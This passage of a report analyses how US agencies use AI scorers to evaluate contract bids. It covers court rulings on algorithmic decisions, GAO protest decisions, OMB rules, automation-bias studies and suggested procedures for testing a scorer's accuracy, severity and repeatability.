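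Human scorers' errors differ and so partly cancel, even though people often misjudge what influenced them and no panel could say exactly why it gave a 6 rather than a higher score. Suppose each of D's 24 scores from a human panel contains an independent error with a standard deviation (a typical size) of half a point. The error in D's total then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √24, or about 2.4 points. If an AI scorer instead takes half a point off under every criterion because D writes in short, plain sentences, the errors add up and D loses 12 points out of 240.

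A bias that depends on writing style would change the order of the five companies, since they write differently, whereas one that lowered all their scores equally would not. The agency might also use the same AI scorer in 200 purchases and repeat the bias in all of them, while a prejudiced human evaluator could not sit on that many panels.

Having one scorer for everything does make it easier to test. In an afternoon, an engineer can have a model read D's proposal afresh under another name, which a panel that has already read it can't do. Reviewers tolerate the opacity of human judgment partly because they have no good alternative, but they can test an AI scorer this way.

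So the argument holds when a panel has checked the AI scorer's reasons and adopted them as its own, but it is much weaker for a score that no person has independently judged. Courts outside bid-protest law have already dealt with such scores and decisions.

### Houston's teacher ratings

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, concerned a score that could lead to teachers losing their jobs. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a system run by the software company SAS. The software compared the growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the statewide average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and placed the teacher in one of five bands. A teacher at −1.99 was "below" the expected growth,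 and one at −2.01 was "well below". The school district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets, and neither the teachers nor the district could see them. The district did not audit the scores it received. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. If the district found a mistake, it would not correct it promptly. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could alter everyone else's scores.

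The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so they could not be retested. An appeals court had ruled that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitled the controllers to a test of their own. The Houston court held that teachers likewise needed a way to verify their scores, and it refused to dismiss their claim before trial. It also held that when a public body makes high-stakes employment decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. It did not order SAS to reveal anything.

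The district had argued that the score was only one factor and that a hearing officer was free to ignore it. The court did not believe that an officer could freely ignore the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. It mentioned State v. Loomis, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a computerised risk score in criminal sentencing as a factor that did not determine the outcome. The two rulings are compatible if the test is how much the score determined the outcome in practice.

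The teachers lost their other claims. The court accepted that a government may rationally use a blunt tool, so the surviving claim was about whether teachers could verify their scores, not whether EVAAS measured teaching well. The court used "accurate" to mean that SAS had calculated a score from the right data, by SAS's own method, with properly tested software.

*Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported a settlement that October, so no trial tested the ruling. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 towards the legal costs.

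A losing bidder could not simply copy the teachers' claim, because due process protects existing interests, such as a teacher's contract, and a company usually has no comparable interest in a contract it hoped to win. The bidder could more easily adapt the teachers' reasoning. If a vendor refuses to disclose the prompt, model version and settings behind a score, the agency can't show that the software followed the required rubric.

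Language models make scores harder to check, because even someone with full access may get a different number on a second run. That person would have to run the AI scorer many times and see whether the recorded score falls within the usual range. But D can check its own 6 without B's proposal, because the AI scorer assesses each proposal separately. If it ranked the proposals against one another, D would need everyone's data to check its own result, as in Houston.

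### Italy's teacher assignments

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), has gone further than the Houston court. Its *Sentenza n. 2270* (April 2019) dealt with secondary-school teachers whom the education ministry had hired in a national recruitment drive and assigned to posts using software. Some teachers with years of service were sent hundreds of kilometres from home, to areas they had never requested, while less experienced colleagues got the places they wanted. These results appeared to contradict a statute that required the ministry to work through each teacher's preferences in order.

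The court held that public bodies should generally be encouraged to use software for large numbers of routine applications. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative act, subject to the same transparency and judicial review as any other. People had to be able to find out who had written it, how they had developed it, how it reached its results, and which priorities and data it used. The ministry also had to explain the legal rule behind the technical formula in terms that citizens and judges could understand. Nobody could tell how the software had assigned the posts, and the court held that this alone invalidated the procedure.

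A similar dispute over teacher transfers led to the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). The ministry argued that the algorithm simply put its directives into mathematical form. The court held that a public body must prove such a claim and explain it in technical terms. It also set minimum guarantees for any use of algorithms in public decisions. The method and criteria must be fully knowable, and the body that holds the legal power must be able to check the result and take responsibility for it. Where an automated decision significantly affects someone, a human must be able to confirm or reject it. The court also held that suppliers could not plead confidentiality, because a company that provides software for the exercise of public authority accepts the transparency this requires.

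In April, the court held that officials could not hand discretion over to software. In December, however, it saw no reason to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, which opens the way to using them to judge the quality of a bid.

Both disputes concerned software for assigning posts, where someone could in principle write out the rule. Nobody can translate the billions of numbers inside a language model into a legal rule, so a strict reading of the April ruling might rule out using one to determine scores. The December ruling is less restrictive. In that case, the court faulted the ministry for not explaining at least its instructions to the software and how the software worked, as far as anyone could reconstruct them. For an AI scorer, the instructions would be the rubric, the prompt and the settings.

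Italy has since written these principles into its 2023 public contracts code. Article 30 entitles bidders to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that concern them, and requires the involvement of a person who can check, confirm or refute the result.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

The Italian code's phrase about meaningful information comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Automated credit assessment* (2025), by the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the court's February 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on what the phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which left the refusal unexplained.

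An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, and the value it had given the customer on each factor. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after it scored the customer, so that the customer could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It did not consider a formula enough, because the explanation had to be concise and intelligible. It suggested telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see. A national law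 could not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

This comes closer to requiring the cause of a score than anything in bid-protest law. A plausible account of the customer's finances would not be enough if the software had worked differently. But the kind of explanation the court suggested does not require anyone to look inside the software. For example, a research funder could tell an applicant that a partner's letter of support would have raised its score from 6 to 7, and could test this by adding a letter and running the AI scorer again.

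The GDPR right belongs to individuals, so Company D could not use it, though an examination candidate or a grant applicant might. It applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. Having someone routinely sign off each score may therefore not be enough to avoid the right.

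Robles (2026) reported in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* that a contractor is suing over a $450 million Army award, alleging that the Army used AI inappropriately in making it. A ruling on that allegation could show whether a US court will accept an agency's written reasons when a bidder disputes how AI contributed to them.

### A different standard when the AI determines the score

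These cases support two standards of explanation, depending on what the AI scorer did.

If the model only assisted, the agency should have to give a justification. The reasons must fit the criteria and be supported by the submission, and the panel must have checked them and relied on them at the time. The agency doesn't have to explain why the model proposed the score it did. D's missing handover manager would be reason enough for a 6 if the panel had looked for a manager itself and judged how much the omission mattered. The 6 would still be the model's score if the panel had confirmed the omission but accepted the number without further thought.

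If the AI scorer determined the score, the agency should have to supply both the same justification and an explanation of what caused the score. It should be able to produce the instructions and data behind the score and let an independent person rerun the AI scorer. It should also be able to show, by changing one feature of the submission at a time, which features affected the score and whether irrelevant ones, such as the company's name, did. The reasons the model wrote alongside the score are not enough, since they may not reflect how it reached the score. This standard does not require an account of every internal step of the software, because none of the three courts asked for one.

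The agency's own description of its process should not settle which standard applies. In Houston, the hearing officer could in theory ignore the score, but this mattered little given the district's official targets. A reviewer could look at how long the panel spent, what it changed and what checks it recorded in its notes. If three people reviewed 120 proposed findings together in two hours, an average of one minute each, and changed none, it would be hard to argue that the AI scorer was merely assisting. A high acceptance rate alone is weaker evidence, because a good AI scorer should often be right.

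The answer can also differ between bidders in the same competition. If the agency used the AI scorer's ranking to eliminate Company E before anyone had read its proposal, that ranking determined E's result, even if the panel then assessed the other four proposals carefully.

The stricter standard is an inference from constitutional law, Italian administrative law and EU data protection law, and GAO does not have to adopt it. Meeting it might not be enough in a US federal purchase, because an agency that could explain exactly how its AI scorer chose Company B would still have to show that the source selection authority had exercised independent judgment.

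## Deciding what the AI may do and telling bidders

An agency settles much of its legal position before any proposal arrives, when it decides which parts of the evaluation to give to a model. The model's role can range from finding the page where Company D describes its handover, which leaves the judging to the panel, to writing the award decision, which may leave the source selection authority with little to do but sign. This range includes seven roles, and a losing bidder generally has more to attack as the model takes on more of the evaluation.

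### From checking format to drafting the decision

**Checking format.** Page limits, missing forms and unsigned certificates are mostly matters of fact, and anyone can verify the result in a minute. But if the tool misses an attachment and the agency rejects the proposal because of it, the bidder has a strong case that the rejection was unreasonable. An official should therefore open the file before excluding anyone.

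**Locating passages.** The tool points to the pages that bear on a criterion, and the evaluator reads those pages. This saves time in a 300-page proposal, and the evaluator still works from the bidder's own words. But the bidder can complain that the agency ignored part of the proposal. GAO's decision in *R&K Enterprise Solutions, Inc* (2022) gives agencies some protection. The protester had mentioned a cybersecurity framework when describing past work, but not in the section where the solicitation told bidders to explain their approach. GAO held that the evaluators did not have to search for it elsewhere. An agency can therefore limit the search to the designated section, provided it does so for every bidder.

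**Summarising.** A summary saves more time because the evaluator may never read the original, but that is also the risk. National Law Review warns that AI summaries can leave out details and make competing proposals look more alike than they are. Suppose B promises an engineer on site all night and D promises an engineer on call. A summary that describes both as "round-the-clock support" omits B's strength, and B could protest that the evaluation did not reflect its proposal.

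**Suggesting strengths and weaknesses.** A model doesn't tire by the fifth proposal, and it may notice a gap that three human evaluators missed. But deciding that a feature benefits the government is already an evaluation. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* considers this role unwise, since these findings are essentially the whole basis for the award in a tradeoff procurement. It also invites protests over unstated criteria and over findings that the proposal does not support.

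**Proposing scores.** The AI scorer in the running example proposes scores. This gives the panel a common starting point across 120 findings, but it also lets the panel easily finish without weighing anything. D can then argue that nobody can explain the 6.

**Comparing submissions.** An AI comparison can protect the agency when evaluators use it to check their scoring, for example by flagging that B received credit for a feature that D also offers. But if they use it to rank bids, the ranking can replace the officials' own tradeoff between price and quality, and a cheaper bidder near the bottom can complain that no official ever considered its price.

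Models are good at turning a long file into a readable draft decision, but the draft may contain a reason that no official had in mind. A protester can then argue that the official did not exercise independent judgment.

This order holds only if a person can change the output before it takes effect. An automatic format check that rejects proposals exposes the agency to more risk than a draft decision that the official rewrites line by line.

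### Independent judgment and the limits on delegation

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.308 Source selection decision* allows the source selection authority to use reports and analyses prepared by others, as long as the decision represents that official's own judgment. GAO has accepted substantial help under this rule. Public Contracting Institute's *Independent Judgment of Source Selection Authority* reports that in December 2022 GAO denied the protest in Peraton, which concerned a Social Security Administration purchase. A contract specialist had done most of the work on the award summary. According to PubKGroup's *CO Delegated Much of the Source Selection Work*, GAO was satisfied because the specialist had worked under the direction and supervision of the contracting officer, who was also the source selection authority.

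An agency could cite Peraton to defend an AI-drafted decision. The comparison works if the official decides first and then has the model write up the reasons, but it is weaker if the official asks the model which company should win and why. A specialist can explain a sentence months later, or tell the contracting officer that the file doesn't support it. It is safer for the official to write down the choice, and the two or three differences that decided it, before any drafting starts. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* adds that a model's reasoning text is probably no substitute for the documented judgment that 15.308 requires.

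Separately, section 7.503 of the codified FAR forbids agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions", meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it. Its examples include awarding contracts and serving as a voting member of a source selection board. It lists contractors' technical evaluation of proposals elsewhere, among work that agencies may generally contract out but that can come close to being inherently governmental, depending on how the contractor does it.

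The section was written for contractors and does not mention software, so applying it to an AI scorer is partly an analogy. It applies most directly when a vendor writes the prompts, runs the model and delivers scores. The distinction between advising and voting is useful even where the section does not apply directly. A panel that reads the AI scorer's 7 and then agrees on a 6 has treated the score as advice. If the agency instead averages the 7 with three human scores, it in effect gives the model a quarter of the vote.

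### When numbers replace reasons

In the R&K case, officials let total scores determine their decision. The Air Force was buying training and operations support at Langley Air Force Base. Its evaluators gave each proposal 5, 4, 3 or 0 points on each of six criteria, and a formula in the solicitation turned these into a weighted total.

| | CETA (winner) | R&K |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted technical score | 443.33 | 382.5 |
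| Evaluated price | $139,961,150 | $112,053,150 |

The evaluation board recommended CETA because the government would gain "14.7% more value in technical superiority" for a 22.1% higher price, and because 60.83 extra points outweighed $27 million. The deciding official described some of CETA's strengths but never mentioned R&K.

GAO rejected all of R&K's complaints about the findings and scores but sustained the protest because the official had not compared the two proposals. GAO would have ruled the same way even if the official had adopted the board's reasoning, because the board had compared the point totals but not the strengths and weaknesses behind them.

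GAO also could not tell how the board had arrived at 14.7%. Dividing each gap by the average of the two bidders' figures reproduces both percentages. Measured from R&K's offer, which is how most readers would understand "more", CETA had 15.9% more points for 24.9% more money. Neither set of percentages shows what the Air Force would get for the extra $27.9 million. A language model can write a confident comparison like the board's about any two totals.

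In another decision that PubKGroup describes, GAO held that a rating needs more than a mechanical count of strengths and weaknesses. The agency had rated a quotation "acceptable" without explaining how the two offset each other. An AI scorer told to award a 7 for "more strengths than weaknesses" would repeat this error in every score.

GAO's *Alpha Omega Integration, LLC* (2021) concerned a different failure. The Department of Agriculture was buying IT support, and its two leading bidders, Alpha Omega and Synergy, had identical ratings on all three non-price factors. The contracting officer had clearly exercised judgment, disagreeing with several of the evaluators' conclusions and deciding that Synergy was stronger on the two most important factors. Synergy won although Alpha Omega's price was $586,211.58 lower.

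The department defended the award by pointing to this independent judgment. GAO replied that the question was whether the department had compared the quotations on their qualities and documented why it chose one. In the decision memorandum, the department had praised Synergy's "technical expertise" and "unique innovative processes" without identifying either. To answer a likely challenge, then, an agency must show both that a human made the decision and that this person recorded what made one submission worth more than the other.

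### Whether people still judge for themselves after seeing a score

An evaluator can sincerely believe that a judgment is independent when a suggested number has shifted it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a scored competition. In it, 228 people screened 48 entries to an innovation competition, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons.

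Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, and the effect was strongest when it recommended rejection. Some of this deference was sensible, because both AI-assisted groups did better than people working alone when measured against in-depth expert reviews. But the AI's written reasons made screeners more likely to follow it without improving their decisions. Agencies may therefore be wrong to assume that an AI scorer's explanation helps the panel catch its mistakes.

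Deference does more harm when the suggestion is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. The radiologists did not also grade the same images unaided, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much of the drop the suggestions caused. Still, expertise gave only partial protection, and grading an X-ray has a much clearer right answer than scoring a staffing plan.

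Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's seems to make them more independent of it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays. The radiologists saw the AI's findings either from the start or only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first took no longer and were less likely to agree with the AI, but this was true even when the AI was right, so the procedure may reduce accuracy.

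*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people. Designs that forced participants to think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that made them decide first, reduced reliance on bad advice. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which suggests that busy evaluators will look for ways around such designs.

None of these people had to defend a written reason before GAO, and a panel that must do so may take more care. Better models make fewer bad suggestions, but an evaluator who has confirmed 50 good ones in a row has less reason to examine the next one closely.

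### Procedures that protect independence

An agency using an AI scorer can choose what its evaluators see, and when.

| Procedure | What speaks for it | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators see the AI's finding and score from the start | Saves the most time | The record cannot show what they would have decided alone |
| Evaluators see the finding and cited passage, but no score | No number to anchor on, and the evidence is easy to check | The finding already labels the feature a strength or a weakness |
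| Evaluators record their own finding and score, then see the AI's | Dated proof of a prior human judgment, and a second look for missed content | Somebody must read every proposal in full, and explain any later change |
| The AI reviews the file only after the panel has agreed its ratings | The panel's judgment owes nothing to the model | The panel may resist reopening a rating, or reopen only one bidder's |

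For the criteria that carry the most weight, it is worth having evaluators record their own view before they see the AI's output. Many panels already have members work alone before they meet, so the agency only needs to hold back the output until those notes are in. Used this way, the tool won't save much reading time, which will disappoint an agency that bought it to avoid reading proposals. For less important criteria, showing evaluators the AI's finding but hiding its score is a reasonable compromise.

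An agency can also measure how much its own panel defers to the AI. In the running example, it could hide the AI's scores on 6 of the 24 criteria, the same 6 for all five companies, or 30 of the 120 scores. It would then compare how far the panel's scores are from the AI's when the panel has seen the AI's scores and when it has not. If these distances are independent and have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/90 + 1/30), or about 0.21 points. The test would probably detect a panel that moved half a point closer to the AI after seeing its scores. Choosing the 6 criteria at random reduces the chance that they are the hardest ones.

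### What agencies tell bidders

US Special Operations Command included one of the more specific notices about AI in a solicitation for professional services to special operations forces, open only to small businesses. The command issued the final request for proposals on 30 March 2026, according to *USSOCOM SOF Global Services Delivery IDIQ* (2024), a contract listing that Govly has since updated.

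Burr & Forman quotes the command as telling bidders that it "may employ AI as a tool to assist" in reviewing proposals by summarising content, identifying compliance with requirements, and "highlighting areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". The command said that appointed government personnel will make all final evaluation judgments and source selection decisions, and that it will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool. It also told bidders that it does not save the tool's output.

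Reserving final judgments for evaluators is a good rule, but it covers only the last step. An evaluator who sees an AI-suggested weakness and agrees with it has made the final judgment, but the experiments above give reason to doubt how independent it was. The phrase "may employ" also leaves a losing bidder unsure whether anyone used the tool on its proposal. Burr & Forman suggest asking at the debriefing.

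How much each listed task matters depends on the competition. *SOF Global Services Delivery (SOFGSD)* (2026), from Sweetspot, another contract-listing service, includes machine-written summaries of the contract documents. They describe a contest in which bidders score themselves against a matrix, officials check the claims against supporting documents, and the top 15 win places on a contract worth up to $2.65 billion. Compliance checking could be the riskiest of the three tasks there, because a tool that misreads one staffing table could move a company from 15th place to 16th. Suggested strengths and weaknesses would matter more in later competitions for individual orders, which the wording of the notice also appears to cover.

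A more useful notice would state what the AI does under each evaluation factor, whether evaluators judge the proposal before seeing the AI's output, and who checks that output against the proposal. This detail helps the agency because bidders must normally object to an announced procedure before proposals are due, when it is still easy to change. Bidders could still complain afterwards that the tool made mistakes or that the agency did not follow its own notice.

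### The "high-impact" label

Civilian agencies must also follow OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, safety, and a person's or organisation's access to employment, credit, "other programs" or critical government resources. A use can still be high-impact with a human in the loop.

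Timm (2026) argues in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* that there is "no doubt" that AI bid evaluation qualifies, because disqualifying a bid, ranking proposals or assigning strengths and weaknesses directly affects who wins. Timm is a partner at Burr & Forman who represents contractors in protests.

OMB's text does not settle whether bid evaluation is a high-impact use of AI. OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, among them decisions about federal employment and benefits, and bid evaluation is not one of them. The list is not exhaustive, so agencies must apply the definition, and it is debatable whether a contract counts as a "program" or a "critical" resource. OMB also notes that AI can form part of a decision process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. A passage finder would probably fall outside the category for that reason. The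 case for including an AI scorer is much stronger if its numbers decide which companies stay in the competition, and an agency would be prudent to treat such a scorer as high-impact.

The label brings seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment, if necessary by querying the service and observing its output
- an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review, and which the official accepting the risk must sign
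- continued monitoring, including periodic human review
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight suited to the use
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for which an agency may adapt an existing process
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had a year from 3 April 2025 to document these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive individual requirements in writing.

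Most civilian agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and Timm's main evidence comes from these inventories. Timm counted more than 50 entries in 2026 that involved procurement or administrative functions and used generative AI or related language tools. Agencies had labelled one of them high-impact. Many of these tools may never be used on a bid, so the count does not show that the other entries involve undisclosed AI scoring. But one entry, from the Department of Health and Human Services, is titled "Assisting reviews and co-drafting technical evaluation documents", which sounds very close to AI scoring.

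Timm also cites a June 2026 report in which the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs criticised the department for leaving its chatbot, VA GPT, off the high-impact list. Leaders had left it off because they equated AI chat tools with a search engine. The report was about clinical use, so it supports the general charge of careless labelling more than the specific claim about procurement.

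Timm goes further than M-25-21 on two points. Timm treats the Defense Department as exempt from the rules, but OMB exempts it only from particular duties, such as the inventory. The minimum practices do not cover intelligence agencies or AI within national security systems, but the rest of the department has to follow them. Timm also argues that agencies must disclose high-impact use in the solicitation, but M-25-21 contains no such duty. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that the companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers how agencies acquire AI, so a disclosure rule there would most naturally apply when an agency is buying an AI product, not when it is using one to evaluate bids for a help desk.

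A wrong label would probably not win a protest on its own, because OMB wrote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. In practice, the memorandum matters to bidders because compliance would produce a signed impact assessment and test results, which both they and the agency could cite as evidence. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* reports Timm's view that companies such as Salient and TRAX, which have both alleged improper AI use, will struggle to prove it if agencies do not report what they use.

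## Testing the AI's accuracy and repeatability before use

The test results that OMB requires for high-impact AI are worth having even if an agency doesn't classify its AI scorer as high-impact. Without them, nobody can tell whether Company D's score of 6 is close to what experts would have given, or whether the AI would have given a 7 on a second run.

The agency should finish testing before it opens any bids. Small changes to a prompt can alter scores, so an official who adjusts the prompt after reading the proposals can change who wins, even unintentionally. Test records dated before the bid deadline are good evidence that nobody did this.

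### The procedure

Suppose the agency in the running example has 40 proposals from earlier purchases of help-desk and software support. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the rubric.** Copy each criterion exactly as the solicitation will state it, and describe what earns each score.
2. **Get expert scores.** Two experienced evaluators, working separately and without AI output, score the 40 proposals under five of the new criteria. The original panels' ratings are a poor substitute, because those panels applied other criteria and recorded one agreed rating, which hides how much the members disagreed.
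3. **Set some proposals aside.** Use 10 to write and adjust the prompt. Keep the other 30 for the test, which gives 150 test findings.
4. **Write down the pass marks** before running the test.
5. **Run the test.** Score each of the 150 combinations five times, and have someone check the findings from one run against the proposals.
6. **Freeze the version that passed,** including the model, prompt and settings.

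The pass marks below are only examples. An agency should choose its own according to how much harm an error could do.

| Measure | How to get it | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The AI scorer's average score minus the experts' average | Between −0.3 and +0.3 points |
| Typical error | The AI scorer's distance from one expert, compared with the other expert's distance from that expert | No larger than the other expert's |
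| Order | The share of pairs of proposals that the AI scorer puts in the same order as both experts | At least 90% |
| Invented facts | Findings that describe something the proposal does not contain | None in 150 |
| Missed defects | Copies of 30 proposals from which an official has deleted a required item | At least 29 reported |
| Repeatability | The standard deviation of the five scores for the same finding | 0.5 points or less on average |

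If none of the 150 test findings contains an invented fact, the agency can be 95% confident that the AI scorer's rate of invented facts is below roughly 2%. At a 2% rate, the chance of seeing none in 150 findings would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. But at a rate just under 2%, the 120 findings in the real evaluation would still contain about two invented facts. To show that the average is below one invented fact in every two evaluations, the agency would need about 720 test findings with none, and even then the panel would have to check each finding in the real evaluation.

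If the AI scorer fails the test, the agency can improve the prompt and try again, but it needs new test proposals because it used the old ones to improve the prompt. The agency can also give the tool a smaller job, such as locating passages.

### Comparing a model's marks with expert marks

A stark failure in such a comparison comes from procurement law. Poland's National Appeal Chamber (also translated as the National Board of Appeal) decides disputes over public contracts, and lawyers must take an examination to join it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) gave three language models the 2025 examination under the human candidates' time limits, and the official examiners marked their answers.

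In the written part, a candidate has 120 minutes to write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, the candidate needs at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. After the examiners marked the three models' judgments, the researchers asked another model, GPT-4o, to mark them too. They gave it the official criteria, the points available for each, and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners, legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (out of 30) |
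|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The examiners failed all three judgments, but GPT-4o's marks would have passed them all comfortably. The examiners found citations of articles that do not exist and, in the judgment written by GPT-4.1, a legal problem that the facts did not raise. GPT-4o largely missed such errors. It gave every judgment 8 out of 10 for language, which was much closer to the examiners' marks of 7, 7 and 3. The examiners admitted that the judgments had at first impressed them too.

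Lowering all of GPT-4o's marks by the same amount would not have made them usable. They were about 63 points too high on average, and subtracting 63 from each leaves 25, 27 and 22. Bielik's judgment would still score almost as high as the others, although the examiners thought it was far worse.

GPT-4o is an old model and marked only three judgments, so these numbers are weak evidence of how well current models would do. AI wrote all three judgments, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would have given a good human answer a higher mark or given nearly everything 85 to 90. An agency's own test should therefore include strong, middling and weak proposals.

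In the same project, GPT-4.1 extracted facts such as dates and fees from 101 appeals with an average accuracy of about 98%. But a tool can be good at checking format and bad at judging quality, so an agency should test each job separately. Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is rare. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that always answered "on time" would have been right 96% of the time without catching any late ones.

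For the multiple-choice part, the researchers tried several ways of supplying GPT-4.1 with legal texts and chose the one that did best on earlier examinations, where it answered 88.4% of the questions correctly. In the real examination it scored 74%, while a simpler method they had rejected would have scored 84%. The examiners said the difficulty of the questions had changed, which may explain part of the drop. But a system usually scores better on the material its developers used to choose it, which is why the procedure above sets 30 proposals aside.

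More recent models agree with experts much better, at least on definite questions. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research papers that followed up on scientists' earlier work, and used an automated grader to check the papers against conditions the scientists had set. The scientists then read some of the papers without knowing which AI had written them. The grader agreed with all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. Where its rubric covered the weaknesses they raised as reviewers, it agreed on 83%, and on scientific quality and impact it agreed on 64%. None of the 135 papers in the benchmark met every condition, so a grader that failed nearly everything would also have agreed with the scientists often. But agreement would probably decline in a similar way in procurement, because whether a staffing plan is convincing is a much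 less definite question than whether a proposal names a handover manager.

An AI scorer can also look accurate while doing no better than a rule that ignores the text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several automated judges with human ratings on nine sets of texts. On one set, a rule that gave the same answers for every text matched the human rating 60% of the time, while the three language models in the main comparison matched it between 39% and 55% of the time. Many procurement panels give most proposals a middling rating, so the agency should check that its scorer matches human scores more often than a rule that always gives the most common score.

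### Severity and halo effects

Two examiners can rank exam scripts in the same order even if one marks far more harshly, a difference examination boards call severity. Correlation, the usual statistic for comparing markers, does not measure this difference. If an expert gives three proposals 5, 6 and 7 and the AI scorer gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though each of the AI's scores is two points lower.

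*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity in 12 models from four companies. The study was pre-registered, meaning that its hypotheses and analysis rules were fixed before data collection. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. Each model scored every essay it was given at least three times. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are now several releases old.

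On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so an agency that chose a scorer by correlation alone could not have told the lenient one from the harsh one. On the English essays, the average marks of the two trained humans differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

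A model that marks every proposal too harshly by the same amount can still change outcomes when the solicitation sets a minimum score or a boundary between ratings. Sunkavalli tried a pass mark of 600 with one of the harsher models, and 56% of the essays passed under the human marks but failed under the model's. Correcting for the model's average severity, using 100 essays with human marks, cut this to 10%. But another 16% now passed despite failing under the human marks, so the model still gave the wrong result for roughly a quarter of the essays. An agency should not exclude a bidder on such a score alone.

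One correction may not suit all proposals, either. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models marked strong essays too low relative to weak ones. On another set they did the opposite, and on the last there was no clear pattern. A scorer that marks strong proposals too low relative to weak ones would understate the advantage of an excellent, expensive proposal, so the agency should check severity separately for its strong and weak test proposals.

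When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, the models' order from lenient to harsh changed considerably, but paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric barely changed it. A correction that an agency works out for one rubric may therefore be wrong for the next.

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one part of a submission raises the scores for others. Company B's excellent staffing plan might lift its score for cyber security. Sunkavalli measured this by calculating how strongly the scores for different criteria were still correlated after a statistical model had accounted for each essay's overall quality. The planned comparison suggested that AI models showed at least as much halo as trained humans, but it used Portuguese essays for the models and English ones for the humans. In a later check, the models scored the same English essays as the humans, under the same criteria, and none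 showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers. The two comparisons suggest opposite conclusions, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

There is better evidence for the remedy, which is to score each criterion in a separate request. In a test of six cheaper models, this roughly halved the halo effect. The AI scorer in the running example already works this way. However, separate requests do not reliably make scores more accurate. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with requests that covered a whole rubric, accuracy differed significantly in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and each method was more accurate in two of those.

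### How often a second run gives a different answer

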